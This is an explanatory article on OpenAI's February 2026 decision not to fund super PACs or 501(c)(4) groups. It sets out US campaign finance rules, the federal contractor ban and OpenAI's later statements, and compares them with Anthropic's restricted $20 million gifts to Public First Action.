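# OpenAI's decision not to fund super PACs

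## How a US company can spend money on politics

In February 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told staff in a memo that the company would not make political donations like the $20 million its rival Anthropic had just announced. He added that employees could support whom they liked. Lehane told CNN's Hadas Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*, that OpenAI was not giving to political action committees (PACs) or 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending.

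A US company can put money into politics in several ways, and the rules for each differ sharply. Federal law separates contributions, which go to a candidate, party or committee, from independent expenditures, which pay for messages that urge a vote for or against a candidate and are not coordinated with a candidate or party. Congress caps or bans many contributions, but since 2010 the courts have let almost anyone, including companies, spend without limit on independent messages. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers these rules for federal races. Ballot measures fall under state law, and lobbying has its own disclosure rules.

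### The routes compared

The dollar figures below apply to the 2025–26 election cycle and come from the FEC's *Contribution limits*.

| Route | Who may pay | How much | What the money may buy | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift to a federal candidate | Individuals and PACs; never a corporation | $3,500 per election from an individual | Anything the campaign needs | Donors' names in the campaign's FEC reports |
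| Employee-funded PAC | Staff, voluntarily; the company may cover running costs | $5,000 a year from each person; the PAC may then give a candidate up to $5,000 per election | Limited gifts to candidates, parties and other PACs | Money in and out, in FEC reports |
| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions and other groups, but not federal contractors or foreign nationals | No limit | Independent expenditures; no gifts to candidates | Donors' names in FEC reports, though a donor may itself be a nonprofit with unnamed backers |
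| 501(c)(4) "social welfare" nonprofit | Individuals and companies | No limit | Public education and issue campaigns, lobbying, and some election work | Generally no donors' names |
| State ballot measure committee | Individuals and companies | As a rule, no limit | Campaigning for or against a proposed law, not a candidate | Donors' names in state filings |
| Lobbying | The company itself | No limit | Staff and outside firms who press officials on bills and rules | Quarterly federal reports of spending and subjects |

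An employee-funded PAC, legally a "separate segregated fund", is the closest a corporation can come to giving money to a federal candidate. The company may set up and run the PAC, but the money given to candidates must come from employees' donations. A "multicandidate" committee, roughly one with more than 50 donors that has already supported at least five candidates, can give a candidate up to $5,000. Other PACs have the same $3,500 limit as an individual. OpenAI has no employee-funded PAC, according to a June 2026 company statement covered in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*.

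Tax rules forbid a 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, from making work for or against candidates its primary activity. This is usually read to mean that such work must stay below half of the group's spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. What counts as election work is loosely defined. An ad that praises a member of Congress for supporting AI safeguards and asks viewers to call and encourage them may not count, because it never tells anyone how to vote.

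These nonprofits may also give to super PACs. Suppose a company gives $1 million to a 501(c)(4), which passes the same amount to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the company's name doesn't appear in the filing. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* describes this gap. "Dark money" is the common term for election spending whose source is hidden. A petition filed in May 2015 asked the FEC to revise its rules on how committees report money from corporations and other organisations. Nine years later, in *Contributions from Corporations and Other Organizations to Political Committees* (2024), the FEC declined to start a rulemaking.

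### How unlimited corporate gifts became lawful

Corporations have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs only since 2010, as a result of two court rulings and an agency opinion. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television within 30 days of the 2008 presidential primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts during that period. On 21 January 2010, the Supreme Court ruled for the group in *Citizens United v. FEC*. According to the FEC's summary, the Court reasoned that independent spending does not give rise to corruption or its appearance, so the government's interest in preventing corruption could not justify the ban. The ruling allowed companies to buy their own election advertisements, but it left in place the ban on corporate donations to candidates and upheld the disclosure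 rules.

Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, struck down the federal cap of $5,000 a year on each person's gifts to SpeechNow.org, an association that planned to collect money only from individuals and use it only for independent expenditures. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that does nothing else. They upheld the reporting requirements (FEC, 2010), which is why super PACs still have to name their donors.

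Neither case involved a corporation giving money to somebody else's committee. The FEC combined the two holdings that July, when a committee called Commonsense Ten asked whether it could take unlimited sums from companies and unions as well as individuals. The FEC agreed in *AO 2010-11* (2010), and corporate giving to super PACs has relied on that combination since. Commonsense Ten had promised to refuse money from foreign nationals, national banks, corporations chartered by Congress and federal contractors.

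### A worked example

An OpenAI researcher may give a 2026 candidate for the House of Representatives $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, or $7,000 in all, plus another $3,500 if there is a runoff. The same limits apply to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, because they don't depend on rank or wealth. A spouse has separate limits. OpenAI itself may not give the candidate any money. If it had an employee-funded PAC that qualified as multicandidate, the PAC could give the candidate $10,000 across the primary and general elections.

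The contribution limits don't apply to the super PAC. The researcher and Brockman may each give it any amount, and so may OpenAI, unless the ban on contributions from federal contractors applies to the company.

A person can give far more to a super PAC than to a candidate's campaign. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave $3,500 to a Republican congressman's campaign in 2025, the legal maximum for one election. That same year, Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favours a single national framework for AI. Gizmodo took both figures from FEC records. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, a less senior employee on OpenAI's technical staff, gave $200,000 to a political group called Dream NYC, according to Mission Local. That is more than 28 times the limit on one person's direct donations to a House candidate for a primary and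 a general election combined.

### The ban on federal contractors

A company that sells to the federal government loses much of this freedom. Under the statute, a federal contractor may not contribute, or promise to contribute, to any party, political committee or federal candidate, or "to any person for any political purpose or use". Nobody may solicit such a contribution either. The FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024) defines a contractor as anyone who has, or is bidding on, a contract with a federal agency for goods, services or property, paid for with funds appropriated by Congress. The contract has to be with the federal government itself. The ban begins when the agency requests proposals or negotiations start, whichever is earlier, and lasts until the work is complete or negotiations end, whichever is later.

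The ban covers contributions to super PACs. It does not cover state and local elections, so it would not stop a contractor from funding a ballot measure committee such as the one OpenAI backed in California. It also does not cover the personal money of a contractor's employees, officers and shareholders, so Brockman's own donations would be lawful whatever contracts OpenAI held. A contractor may also run an employee-funded PAC, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line*.

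A federal contractor may give to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit for its educational work, but not for federal elections. Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that a contractor would break the law by earmarking a gift for the nonprofit's super PAC, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way". Anthropic, also a Pentagon contractor, disclosed the restrictions on its own gift only after the publication Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the contractor ban.

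There is some doubt about whether the Constitution permits the ban to cover gifts to super PACs. In July 2015 the full D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on contractors' contributions in *Wagner v. FEC* (FEC, 2015). But the plaintiffs were individual contractors who wanted to give to candidates and parties, and their lawyer told the judges that super PACs were "not at issue here" (D.C. Circuit, 2015). The trial judge had earlier expressed "substantial doubt" about applying the ban to super PAC gifts, in a passage that the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many campaign finance limits, later quoted to the FEC. The oil company Marathon raised the same argument when the FEC pursued it for super PAC gifts made while it held a few minor government contracts. Marathon settled for an $85,000 penalty, according to Mondaq's *FEC Punishes Major Oil Company for Super PAC Contributions*. A company that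 relied on this argument would risk becoming a test case.

Penalties for illegal donations from federal contractors are modest. The Hamilton Company paid a $56,000 penalty for a $300,000 super PAC donation in the 2020 cycle. Enforcement depends largely on watchdog groups, which find the donations and file complaints because the FEC does not search campaign reports for them, according to *Guarding Against Pay-to-Play in Federal Contracts* by the Campaign Legal Center, itself one of those groups. Enforcement stopped for part of 2025 because the FEC had too few members to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year*.

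### Parents and subsidiaries

Large companies often hold government contracts through a subsidiary, and the FEC generally treats the parent as a separate donor. *Advisory Opinion 1998-11* (1998) set out the test in a case concerning Patriot Holdings, a limited liability company (LLC) that owned 90 per cent of two shipping contractors. The subsidiaries could not donate, but the parent could if it was a distinct legal entity, with the subsidiaries not merely its agents or alter egos, and if its donations came from revenue that the contractors had not generated. Patriot's case was stronger because it did not pay the subsidiaries' salaries and was not liable if they broke their contracts. Sharing officers or directors would not by itself have defeated the separation. But the Commission warned Patriot against funding donations with a $10 million credit line secured on the subsidiaries' government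 receivables, since that would amount to an indirect donation from the contractors.

The FEC now marks that opinion as superseded by its 1999 regulations on LLCs, but it applied the same basic distinction to a super PAC gift in the Chevron case. Public Citizen and several environmental groups complained that Chevron Corporation had given to the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC, while other Chevron companies held federal contracts. Chevron replied that the parent company sold no goods or services and mainly owned shares in other companies, according to the FEC's *MUR 6726 (Congressional Leadership Fund) Factual and Legal Analysis*. The commissioners voted five to one to dismiss the complaint. A contract held by a company several levels below the parent did not make the parent a contractor, according to Inside Political Law's *In Chevron Case, FEC Brings Clarity to the Federal Contractor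 Ban* (2014).

Robert Weissman, then president of Public Citizen, said the distinction "essentially guts the law", because a company can win contracts through one entity and give campaign money through another. This is a fair complaint about the policy, since an official who awards contracts will know which corporate group the donor belongs to. Public Citizen petitioned the FEC to extend the ban to parents and subsidiaries, and the Commission closed the petition.

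The separation is less certain when an LLC has a single owner. In late 2016 the FEC commissioners considered a contractor LLC whose only member was Christoph Mlinarchik, and could not agree on whether the ban applied to him personally. According to the law firm Wiley's *FEC Commissioners Evenly Split on Federal Contractor Question* (2017), Democratic commissioners emphasized that the tax authorities disregarded the LLC and treated its activities as the owner's.

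### OpenAI's contracts in February 2026

The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) names OpenAI Public Sector LLC, of San Francisco, as the contractor on an agreement worth up to $200 million for prototype AI systems, due for completion in July 2026. The department committed just under $2 million at signing. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of federal procurement data, still showed about $2 million committed in March 2026, with the end date moved to June 2027. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists a second agreement, worth $3.5 million, between the same LLC and US Cyber Command from October 2025 to October 2026. Both agreements were running when Lehane wrote to staff.

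Both are "other transaction agreements", a form that the Pentagon favours for AI work and that falls outside the normal procurement regulations, as Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command*. The argument that they are therefore not contracts for the purposes of the ban looks weak, because the FEC's definition depends on an agreement with an agency and payment from appropriated funds, and OpenAI itself called the larger award a "contract". A super PAC gift from OpenAI Public Sector LLC in February 2026 would very probably have been illegal.

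Under the reasoning in the Chevron case, a gift from the parent company, for example from ChatGPT subscription revenue, could have been lawful if the public sector company was genuinely separate and the parent had no federal contract of its own. The second condition is harder to settle. In August 2025 the GSA (2025), which arranges much of the government's purchasing, announced a deal offering ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each, and named its partner only as "OpenAI". If the parent signed, the ban may have applied to it directly, since the FEC's definition sets no minimum price. Sales through a reseller would not have the same effect. HigherGov, for example, lists a 2025 order for ChatGPT licences at a federal health institute under the reseller FCN.

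On 27 February, about two weeks after the memo, OpenAI reached a new agreement with the Pentagon (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). The ban covers negotiations, so if the parent was the one negotiating, the ban would have applied to it from the day talks opened.

The ban could therefore have applied to a company donation, depending on which OpenAI entity gave the money and which ones had signed or were negotiating federal contracts. But the reason Lehane gave Gold for not funding super PACs was control over how the money was spent, and contractor law does not come up in Gold's account.

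## What the memo ruled out and what it left open

OpenAI has not published Lehane's memo, and no news outlet appears to have printed it in full. The public knows of it through one CNN story by Hadas Gold, who quoted ten words of the memo and interviewed Lehane about it.

Gold wrote that the memo went to staff "on Thursday", in the week that Anthropic announced its gift. Anthropic announced it on Thursday, 12 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) and Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026), so the memo almost certainly has the same date. Bloomberg Government published its story at noon UTC, or 4 a.m. in San Francisco, which suggests that Lehane wrote to staff within hours of the news.

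Semafor was already calling OpenAI a "top political spender" that day. It also mentioned an "Open AI-backed super PAC", apparently meaning Leading the Future, although that group's known funding had come from Brockman and outside investors.

### The memo, the interview and CNN's summary

The only phrase Gold's story quotes from the memo is about employees, whom OpenAI lets "express their ideological beliefs in terms of who they support". Gold summarizes the company's own refusal rather than quoting it, writing that OpenAI "won't be making similar donations" and, a little further on, that it won't be making similar moves "anytime soon".

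The mention of 501(c)(4) nonprofits and the reason about control come from Lehane's interview with Gold, and the story paraphrases these too. It quotes Lehane directly as saying that AI should be an issue that "transcends partisan politics". A longer version also quotes him as saying that OpenAI supports a national framework and had already endorsed state and federal bills that year.

The story doesn't quote Lehane declining to donate. Its gist is probably accurate, because OpenAI's later statements agree with most of it. But the exact wording is weak evidence of what OpenAI promised, and people who accuse the company of breaking its word, or credit it with keeping it, are relying on a reporter's summary.

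The summary's phrase "similar donations," meaning donations similar to Anthropic's, is also a weak spot. Gold's story describes the recipient, Public First Action, as a super PAC, but it is a 501(c)(4). A reader who saw only the headline, which is about super PACs, could conclude that OpenAI had refused to do something that Anthropic hadn't done either. Lehane's remark in the interview removes that ambiguity because it covers both super PACs and 501(c)(4)s.

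### "Not yet" and "anytime soon"

At least two versions of the CNN story exist. Gold writes that OpenAI "is not contributing" to these groups in the version on the website of KION, a California television station, but that it "is not yet contributing" in the version Egypt Independent republished. The Egypt Independent version has more material from Lehane and may be a later update, though an editor could equally have trimmed the story for KION.

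"Is not contributing" describes OpenAI's position in February 2026 and does not indicate what it would do later. Adding "yet" suggests that OpenAI was keeping the option open, or even expected to use it. But "yet" is outside the quotation marks, so it may be Gold's word or an editor's rather than Lehane's.

The word "yet" makes little difference, because both versions include "anytime soon", which already makes the refusal temporary. How long it was meant to last is a matter of judgement. The midterm elections were less than nine months away, and a company gift to a super PAC in the summer of 2026 would have been hard to reconcile with "not anytime soon". A gift in 2027, ahead of the next presidential election, would not obviously contradict it.

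The Egypt Independent version has one more detail that the KION version lacks. Gold reports that Brockman and several of OpenAI's top investors had together given more than $100 million to Leading the Future, and adds that Lehane acknowledged this in the memo. Lehane may have acknowledged only that such donations existed, and the total may be Gold's own. But if this version is right, Lehane raised the president's donations in the same memo that told staff the company would not donate.

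### Who, to whom and for how long

According to the February statements, OpenAI as a company was not giving money to PACs or 501(c)(4) nonprofits and did not expect to start soon.

The decision applies to donations by the company. Gold contrasts "the company itself" with its employees and mentions no exception for senior employees. The story doesn't address subsidiaries such as OpenAI Public Sector LLC. Regardless of how subsidiaries are treated under election law, an ordinary reader would take "the company" to include them, and a donation through one would look like an evasion.

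The memo's statements cover funding for PACs, including super PACs, and 501(c)(4)s. They include no end date, no conditions under which OpenAI would change its position, and no promise to disclose a change. They describe OpenAI's current practice and loosely forecast what it will do, which is much weaker than a pledge never to fund super PACs.

### The post of 1 June 2026

OpenAI put a position in writing less than four months later, after employees had pressed Lehane about Leading the Future at a meeting in May. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the text for staff on the day it came out, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). OpenAI published the statement under its own name as *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), so the exact wording is available, which it was not in February.

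OpenAI opens the post by saying that governments, researchers, workers, civil society and the public should shape the future of AI, not any single company. OpenAI wrote that many technology companies have set up employee-funded PACs or pay into existing PACs, and that it has done neither. It also said it had not donated to super PACs or "to political candidates or campaigns".

Federal law already bars OpenAI from giving to federal candidates, so the statement about candidates adds information only about state and local races, where some states allow companies to donate. OpenAI also chose not to have an employee-funded PAC, though setting one up would arguably have been compatible with the February statements, because the donations would have come from staff.

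OpenAI said employees may donate to or advise candidates, campaigns and political organisations in their "personal capacities", and that they speak for themselves when they do. It explicitly applied this to the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future, and said that it neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations". It also said that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views", which goes further than anything reported from the memo.

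The post closes with standards for everyone who campaigns on AI. It says groups should be clear about their policies, be honest about whom they represent, and avoid astroturfing, which means passing off a funded campaign as independent grassroots support. OpenAI asked people to judge its views by what it says and does in public, and promised to keep arguing for them "in our own name". This is the closest the post comes to the argument about control that Lehane had made to Gold.

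In its post, OpenAI wrote "We have not made donations," which covers the past, and "we do not have an employee-funded PAC," which covers the present. It did not write that it *will not* donate. Its one commitment about future donations was "If our approach changes in the future we will be transparent about it." That is more than Lehane is known to have offered in February, but OpenAI did not specify whether it would disclose a donation before or after making it, or in what form.

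### Five gifts, tested against both statements

| Gift | February statements | Post of 1 June |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gives to a super PAC | Not now, and not "anytime soon" | None so far; openness if this changes |
| OpenAI gives to a 501(c)(4) | Not now, according to the interview | No mention |
| OpenAI pays a trade association | No mention | No mention |
| OpenAI gives to a ballot measure committee | No mention | Depends on the meaning of "campaigns" |
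| An executive gives personal money | Permitted | Permitted, as is giving advice |

A donation from OpenAI to a super PAC in February would clearly have contradicted what Lehane had just told staff and CNN. After 1 June, it would have been a change of approach that OpenAI had promised to be open about. That promise adds fairly little in practice, because super PACs have to name their donors anyway.

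A promise of openness would matter much more for a gift to a 501(c)(4), which could otherwise stay secret, but the post doesn't mention these nonprofits. On a strict reading, OpenAI promised to be open only about the approach it had just described, which was to make no gifts to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and to have no employee-funded PAC. A generous reader could take the promise to cover political giving in general. Leaving out 501(c)(4)s may have been an oversight, but OpenAI must have been familiar with them, since Lehane had named them to CNN in February and Anthropic had given its $20 million to one.

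OpenAI has since addressed part of what the memo left open. A company spokesperson said neither OpenAI nor the Brockmans had "donated to or been involved with" Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) affiliated with Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future spokesperson Jesse Hunt said none of the group's affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI.

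Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, had given a different account. On 3 May he told Transformer by text message that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", and he later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leamer should know who pays for the group, but he also wrote that Leading the Future funds it, and he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, whose money had gone to Leading the Future. However, "corporate funders" would be an odd way to describe Brockman and his wife. Two spokespeople have flatly denied that OpenAI paid, though both speak for organisations with an interest in denying it. Public filings are unlikely to settle the question. The denial is more likely true than not on present evidence, but it covers only one network of groups, not all 501(c)(4)s.

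Trade associations fall outside both statements. US tax law usually puts them in a separate category, 501(c)(6), and they may lobby, run advertisements and do some election work. If an association later passed OpenAI's dues to a super PAC, the filing would not name OpenAI, as with a 501(c)(4). OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* includes "memberships and partnerships" among the ways the company advances its policy priorities. In June 2026 OpenAI joined the Family Online Safety Institute (2026), which brings companies together on children's safety online. That membership is very different from election spending, but neither the February statements nor the June post would have prevented OpenAI from joining a more political body.

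Ballot measures raise a different problem. The February statements concern PACs and 501(c)(4)s, and a ballot measure committee is not clearly either, though people often call such committees PACs. The June post said OpenAI had made no donations to "political candidates or campaigns", but OpenAI had backed an effort to pass a ballot measure in California, which most people would call a political campaign. The post's claim is clearly true only if "campaigns" means the campaigns of candidates. OpenAI probably meant that, since the word appears next to "candidates", but it asks others for clarity and could have written "candidates' campaigns".

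Gifts by executives are the one case that both statements expressly allow. Neither statement limits the amount or treats the company's president differently from a junior engineer. The June post also extends the permission to "providing advice". That benefits Lehane, who was consulted when Leading the Future was starting up, as an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Transformer.

### The position by December 2026

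Two days after the June post, OpenAI (2026) published a long public policy agenda. It has detailed positions on safety testing, young users, jobs, deepfakes and data centres, but nothing on PACs or 501(c)(4)s. It also gives details of the "national federal framework" that Lehane had mentioned to Gold. OpenAI backs state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as a model. Once Congress has a comprehensive framework in place, OpenAI supports federal preemption, which would override state laws on the same frontier safety risks. The company has invited people to judge it by its public positions and not by those of Leading the Future, and this agenda is the place to start.

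In September 2026, the company's public policy page had a separate entry on donations, headed "Political action committees and 501(c)(4) organizations". It contained a link to further text and a one-line summary: "Maintaining transparency and accountability in political engagement." So OpenAI treats the two kinds of group as one subject, as Lehane had in February but the June post had not. The summary is about how OpenAI engages in politics, and a company could follow it and still give to either kind of group.

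Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published that same month, lists OpenAI with Anthropic, Sam Altman, Brockman and others who have "collectively given over $180 million" to super PACs and dark money groups connected to the industry. The total combines companies with individuals, and the report gives no separate amount for OpenAI. Given OpenAI's explicit denial in June, this is weak evidence that the company had changed its position and donated.

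The change concerned personal donations. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 1 October 2026) describes a June Slack message in which Brockman told staff that the couple had given Leading the Future $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The article quotes the June post as the company's stance and mentions no revision of it.

There is no public sign that OpenAI had dropped its refusal by early December 2026, a month after the midterms. This is some evidence that it had not given to super PACs, because such a gift would eventually become public. It is much weaker evidence about gifts to 501(c)(4)s, which may never be disclosed.

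## How Anthropic's gift differed from a super PAC donation

On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was contributing $20 million to Public First Action, which it called "a new bipartisan 501(c)(4)". Unlike a super PAC, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit may do election work only as a secondary activity. Anthropic said the group would support public education about AI, promote safeguards and help keep America ahead in the technology.

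Anthropic listed four policy priorities for the group:

- transparency rules that let the public see how frontier AI companies manage risks
- a strong federal framework for AI, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted regulation of the nearest serious dangers, namely AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic also complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side, and said that Public First Action was working to fill the gap. Anthropic did not mention any limit on using its gift in elections.

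### The February headlines

Most outlets described the gift as election money. Bloomberg Government ran the headline "Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety". Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation*, that the company would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates". Semafor called the recipient a super PAC, and the New York Times, in a passage quoted by Political Wire (2026), called it a "new super PAC operation". Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* more accurately described it as an advocacy group with ties to super PACs that planned to back candidates.

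The gift was easy to mistake for a super PAC donation because Anthropic had presented it as an answer to its opponents' political spending, and the recipient, Public First Action, had affiliated super PACs. By July, when Anthropic gave again, Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) described the group as a "lobbying organization".

### Public First Action and its super PACs

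Former Representatives Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded the nonprofit Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The nonprofit is the parent of three super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile of the network, lists them as Public First, the lead committee; Jobs and Democracy PAC, run by Carson and focused on Democrats; and Defending Our Values, run by Stewart and focused on Republicans. Public First Action is easy to confuse with Public First, but it is not itself a super PAC.

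Public First mostly passes money along. It had raised $4.91 million by 30 September 2026 and had made no independent expenditures by early December, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Jobs and Democracy PAC does most of the network's campaigning. The tracker shows that the PAC had made $18.49 million in independent expenditures by 1 December. It had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million from Public First Action.

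The only figures for the nonprofit's own fundraising come from its leaders. Carson told the New York Times in February that the group had raised nearly $50 million. In April he said it had more than $50 million on hand, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). On 30 June the group said it had raised over $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. An anonymous source told Axios for *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* that Anthropic had not given again by then. If both statements are right, about $60 million had come from other donors.

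### What Anthropic's money may not buy

In mid-April, two months after the gift, an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". According to Transformer, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed this before, even though news coverage had assumed there was no such restriction.

On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million. It said that both donations were exclusively for the group's "public education and policy mission", and that the group could not use either to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Anthropic also called for stronger regulation than it had in February, arguing that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine those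 that break the rules and ultimately block dangerous models.

The July wording is broader than April's, which covered only federal elections. In February, the candidates the group was backing included Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, according to Rozen. Anthropic's money could have helped her campaign under the April wording but not under the July wording. Anthropic may have tightened the terms or just described them more fully, and we can't tell which without the gift agreement.

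April's narrower version matches the ban on political contributions by federal contractors, which doesn't cover state races. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. Before the gift, the Washington Examiner had reported that giving through Carson's nonprofit could be a way around the ban, and had asked Anthropic whether it would donate. Anthropic didn't respond. That warning gave Anthropic good reason to restrict the money from the start, so the restriction probably does date from February. But the only public evidence is Anthropic's own statement, which it made after a reporter asked about the contractor ban.

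Anthropic's silence was useful to Public First Action. Transformer argued that the apparent backing of a fast-growing AI company made the group look like a serious counterweight to Leading the Future, and may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who wanted stricter rules. It is unclear how much difference this made, but Anthropic could have corrected the record with one sentence in February.

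Some of Public First Action's ads are hard to classify as either education or election work. In them, the group said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked people to call and urge him to support AI safeguards. The FEC's *Public First Action Inc* page lists the nonprofit as a filer of "electioneering communications", meaning broadcast ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election, whether or not they ask for a vote. Anthropic has not said whether its money may pay for ads like these.

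### Can restricted money still help in elections?

Money is fungible, meaning one dollar can replace another. If a donor restricts a gift to a group's educational work, the group can move its own money from education to elections. The group then complies with the restriction, but the donor has still helped to pay for campaign ads.

Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million of its own and plans to spend $7 million on education and $3 million on elections. A company then gives it $3 million for education only. (These figures are invented.)

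| | Education | Elections |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gift | $7 million | $3 million |
| With the gift, if the group moves its own money | $7 million | $6 million |
| With the gift, if the group moves nothing | $10 million | $3 million |

The company's $3 million goes to education in the last two rows. But in the middle row, election spending rises by the full $3 million and education gets nothing extra.

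The usual reply is that a gift can free only money that the group would otherwise have spent on education. If the group had planned to spend $1 million on education, a $3 million gift could free at most $1 million, and the other $2 million would be new educational spending. So the argument depends on what the group would have done without the gift, which outsiders rarely know.

For a 501(c)(4), though, the reply is weaker than it looks. Tax rules usually limit election work to less than half of such a group's spending, so a group that wants to fund super PACs must also spend heavily on things like education and lobbying. Anthropic's gifts can pay for much of that. Public First Action had such plans. Four days before the date on Anthropic's second announcement, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported a campaign to win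 Republicans and conservatives over to AI safeguards. The group may have been counting on the new gift when it planned the project. If it wasn't, the gift could have freed as much as $15 million of its other money.

Restricted money can also help by raising the amount that the tax rule lets a nonprofit spend on elections. Without the gift, the nonprofit in the example spends $10 million in total and could lawfully spend just under $5 million of that on elections. Once it spends the company's $3 million on education, its total spending is $13 million and the limit rises to just under $6.5 million. Each restricted dollar raises the limit by 50 cents, so Anthropic's $40 million could raise it by up to $20 million, assuming that transfers to super PACs count towards the limit.

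That extra room matters only to a group close to its limit. Public First Action had sent $16.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and Public First by the end of September, about a fifth of the $80 million it said it had raised by June. The limit applies to money spent, not money raised, and the group's total spending isn't public, but it probably wasn't close to the limit.

The Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic among the donors in "an open effort to elect candidates". That description holds only if one accepts the fungibility argument, because the terms of the gifts forbid using the money to elect candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, distinguished the gifts from election spending, reporting that they went to the nonprofit on the condition that the money not be used in elections.

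### The $450,000 for Alex Bores

On 19 February, a week after Anthropic's announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Manhattan who favoured safety rules for AI. Most readers would have assumed that Anthropic was paying.

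The dates fit that assumption. Citation Needed lists only one transfer from Public First Action to its super PACs before the gift, $50,000 in December 2025. Between 17 and 24 February 2026, Public First Action sent them $5.5 million. Judging by how the transfers add up, $650,000 of this probably reached Jobs and Democracy PAC on 17 February, two days before the Bores spending made the news.

If the group kept to the restriction, none of that money came from Anthropic, but Anthropic's gift could still have freed it up. A group that has just received $20 million for its educational work can spend the rest of its money more freely, and $5.5 million in eight days is a large increase from $50,000.

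But the timing has other explanations. Texas and North Carolina held primaries in early March, and the network spent heavily in both. In New York, a rival super PAC had already spent $1.1 million attacking Bores. Public First Action also had plenty of money from other donors. If Carson's figure of nearly $50 million included Anthropic's gift, about $30 million came from them, and the $450,000 purchase was 1.5 per cent of that. The group would very likely have made the purchase without Anthropic.

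Fungibility is a more serious concern for the later spending. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting Bores, who lost the June primary, and it received nearly $10 million from Public First Action between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). A group can find that much unrestricted money far more easily when a sponsor has given it $20 million for educational work. The size of that effect depends on budgets that Public First Action hasn't published.

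### The donors nobody can name

The restriction also makes the super PACs' funding less transparent. Anthropic is the only publicly known donor to Public First Action, and its money is not allowed to go to the super PACs, so whatever the nonprofit sends them must come from donors whose names are secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* made this point in April, when the nonprofit had sent the super PACs at least $5.5 million. By the end of September, the total was at least $16.4 million.

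Transformer found this ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. It added that Leading the Future, the network's main opponent, discloses its super PAC's donors, although its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, almost certainly has undisclosed backers. As of April, Public First Action was the only AI-focused 501(c)(4) that Transformer had found passing money to super PACs.

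Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, citing a general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley who gave $500,000 directly to the Public First super PAC and so appears in its filings, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common, and it's lawful. Transformer conceded that transparency about dangerous AI models and transparency about campaign donors serve different purposes, so wanting one without the other isn't strictly inconsistent. These defenses don't help a Manhattan voter who wanted to know who was paying for the Bores ads.

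The objection applies less to Anthropic. It announced both gifts on its own website, which the law did not require, but in February it left out the condition attached to the money.

### Amodei's $1 million and AnthroPAC

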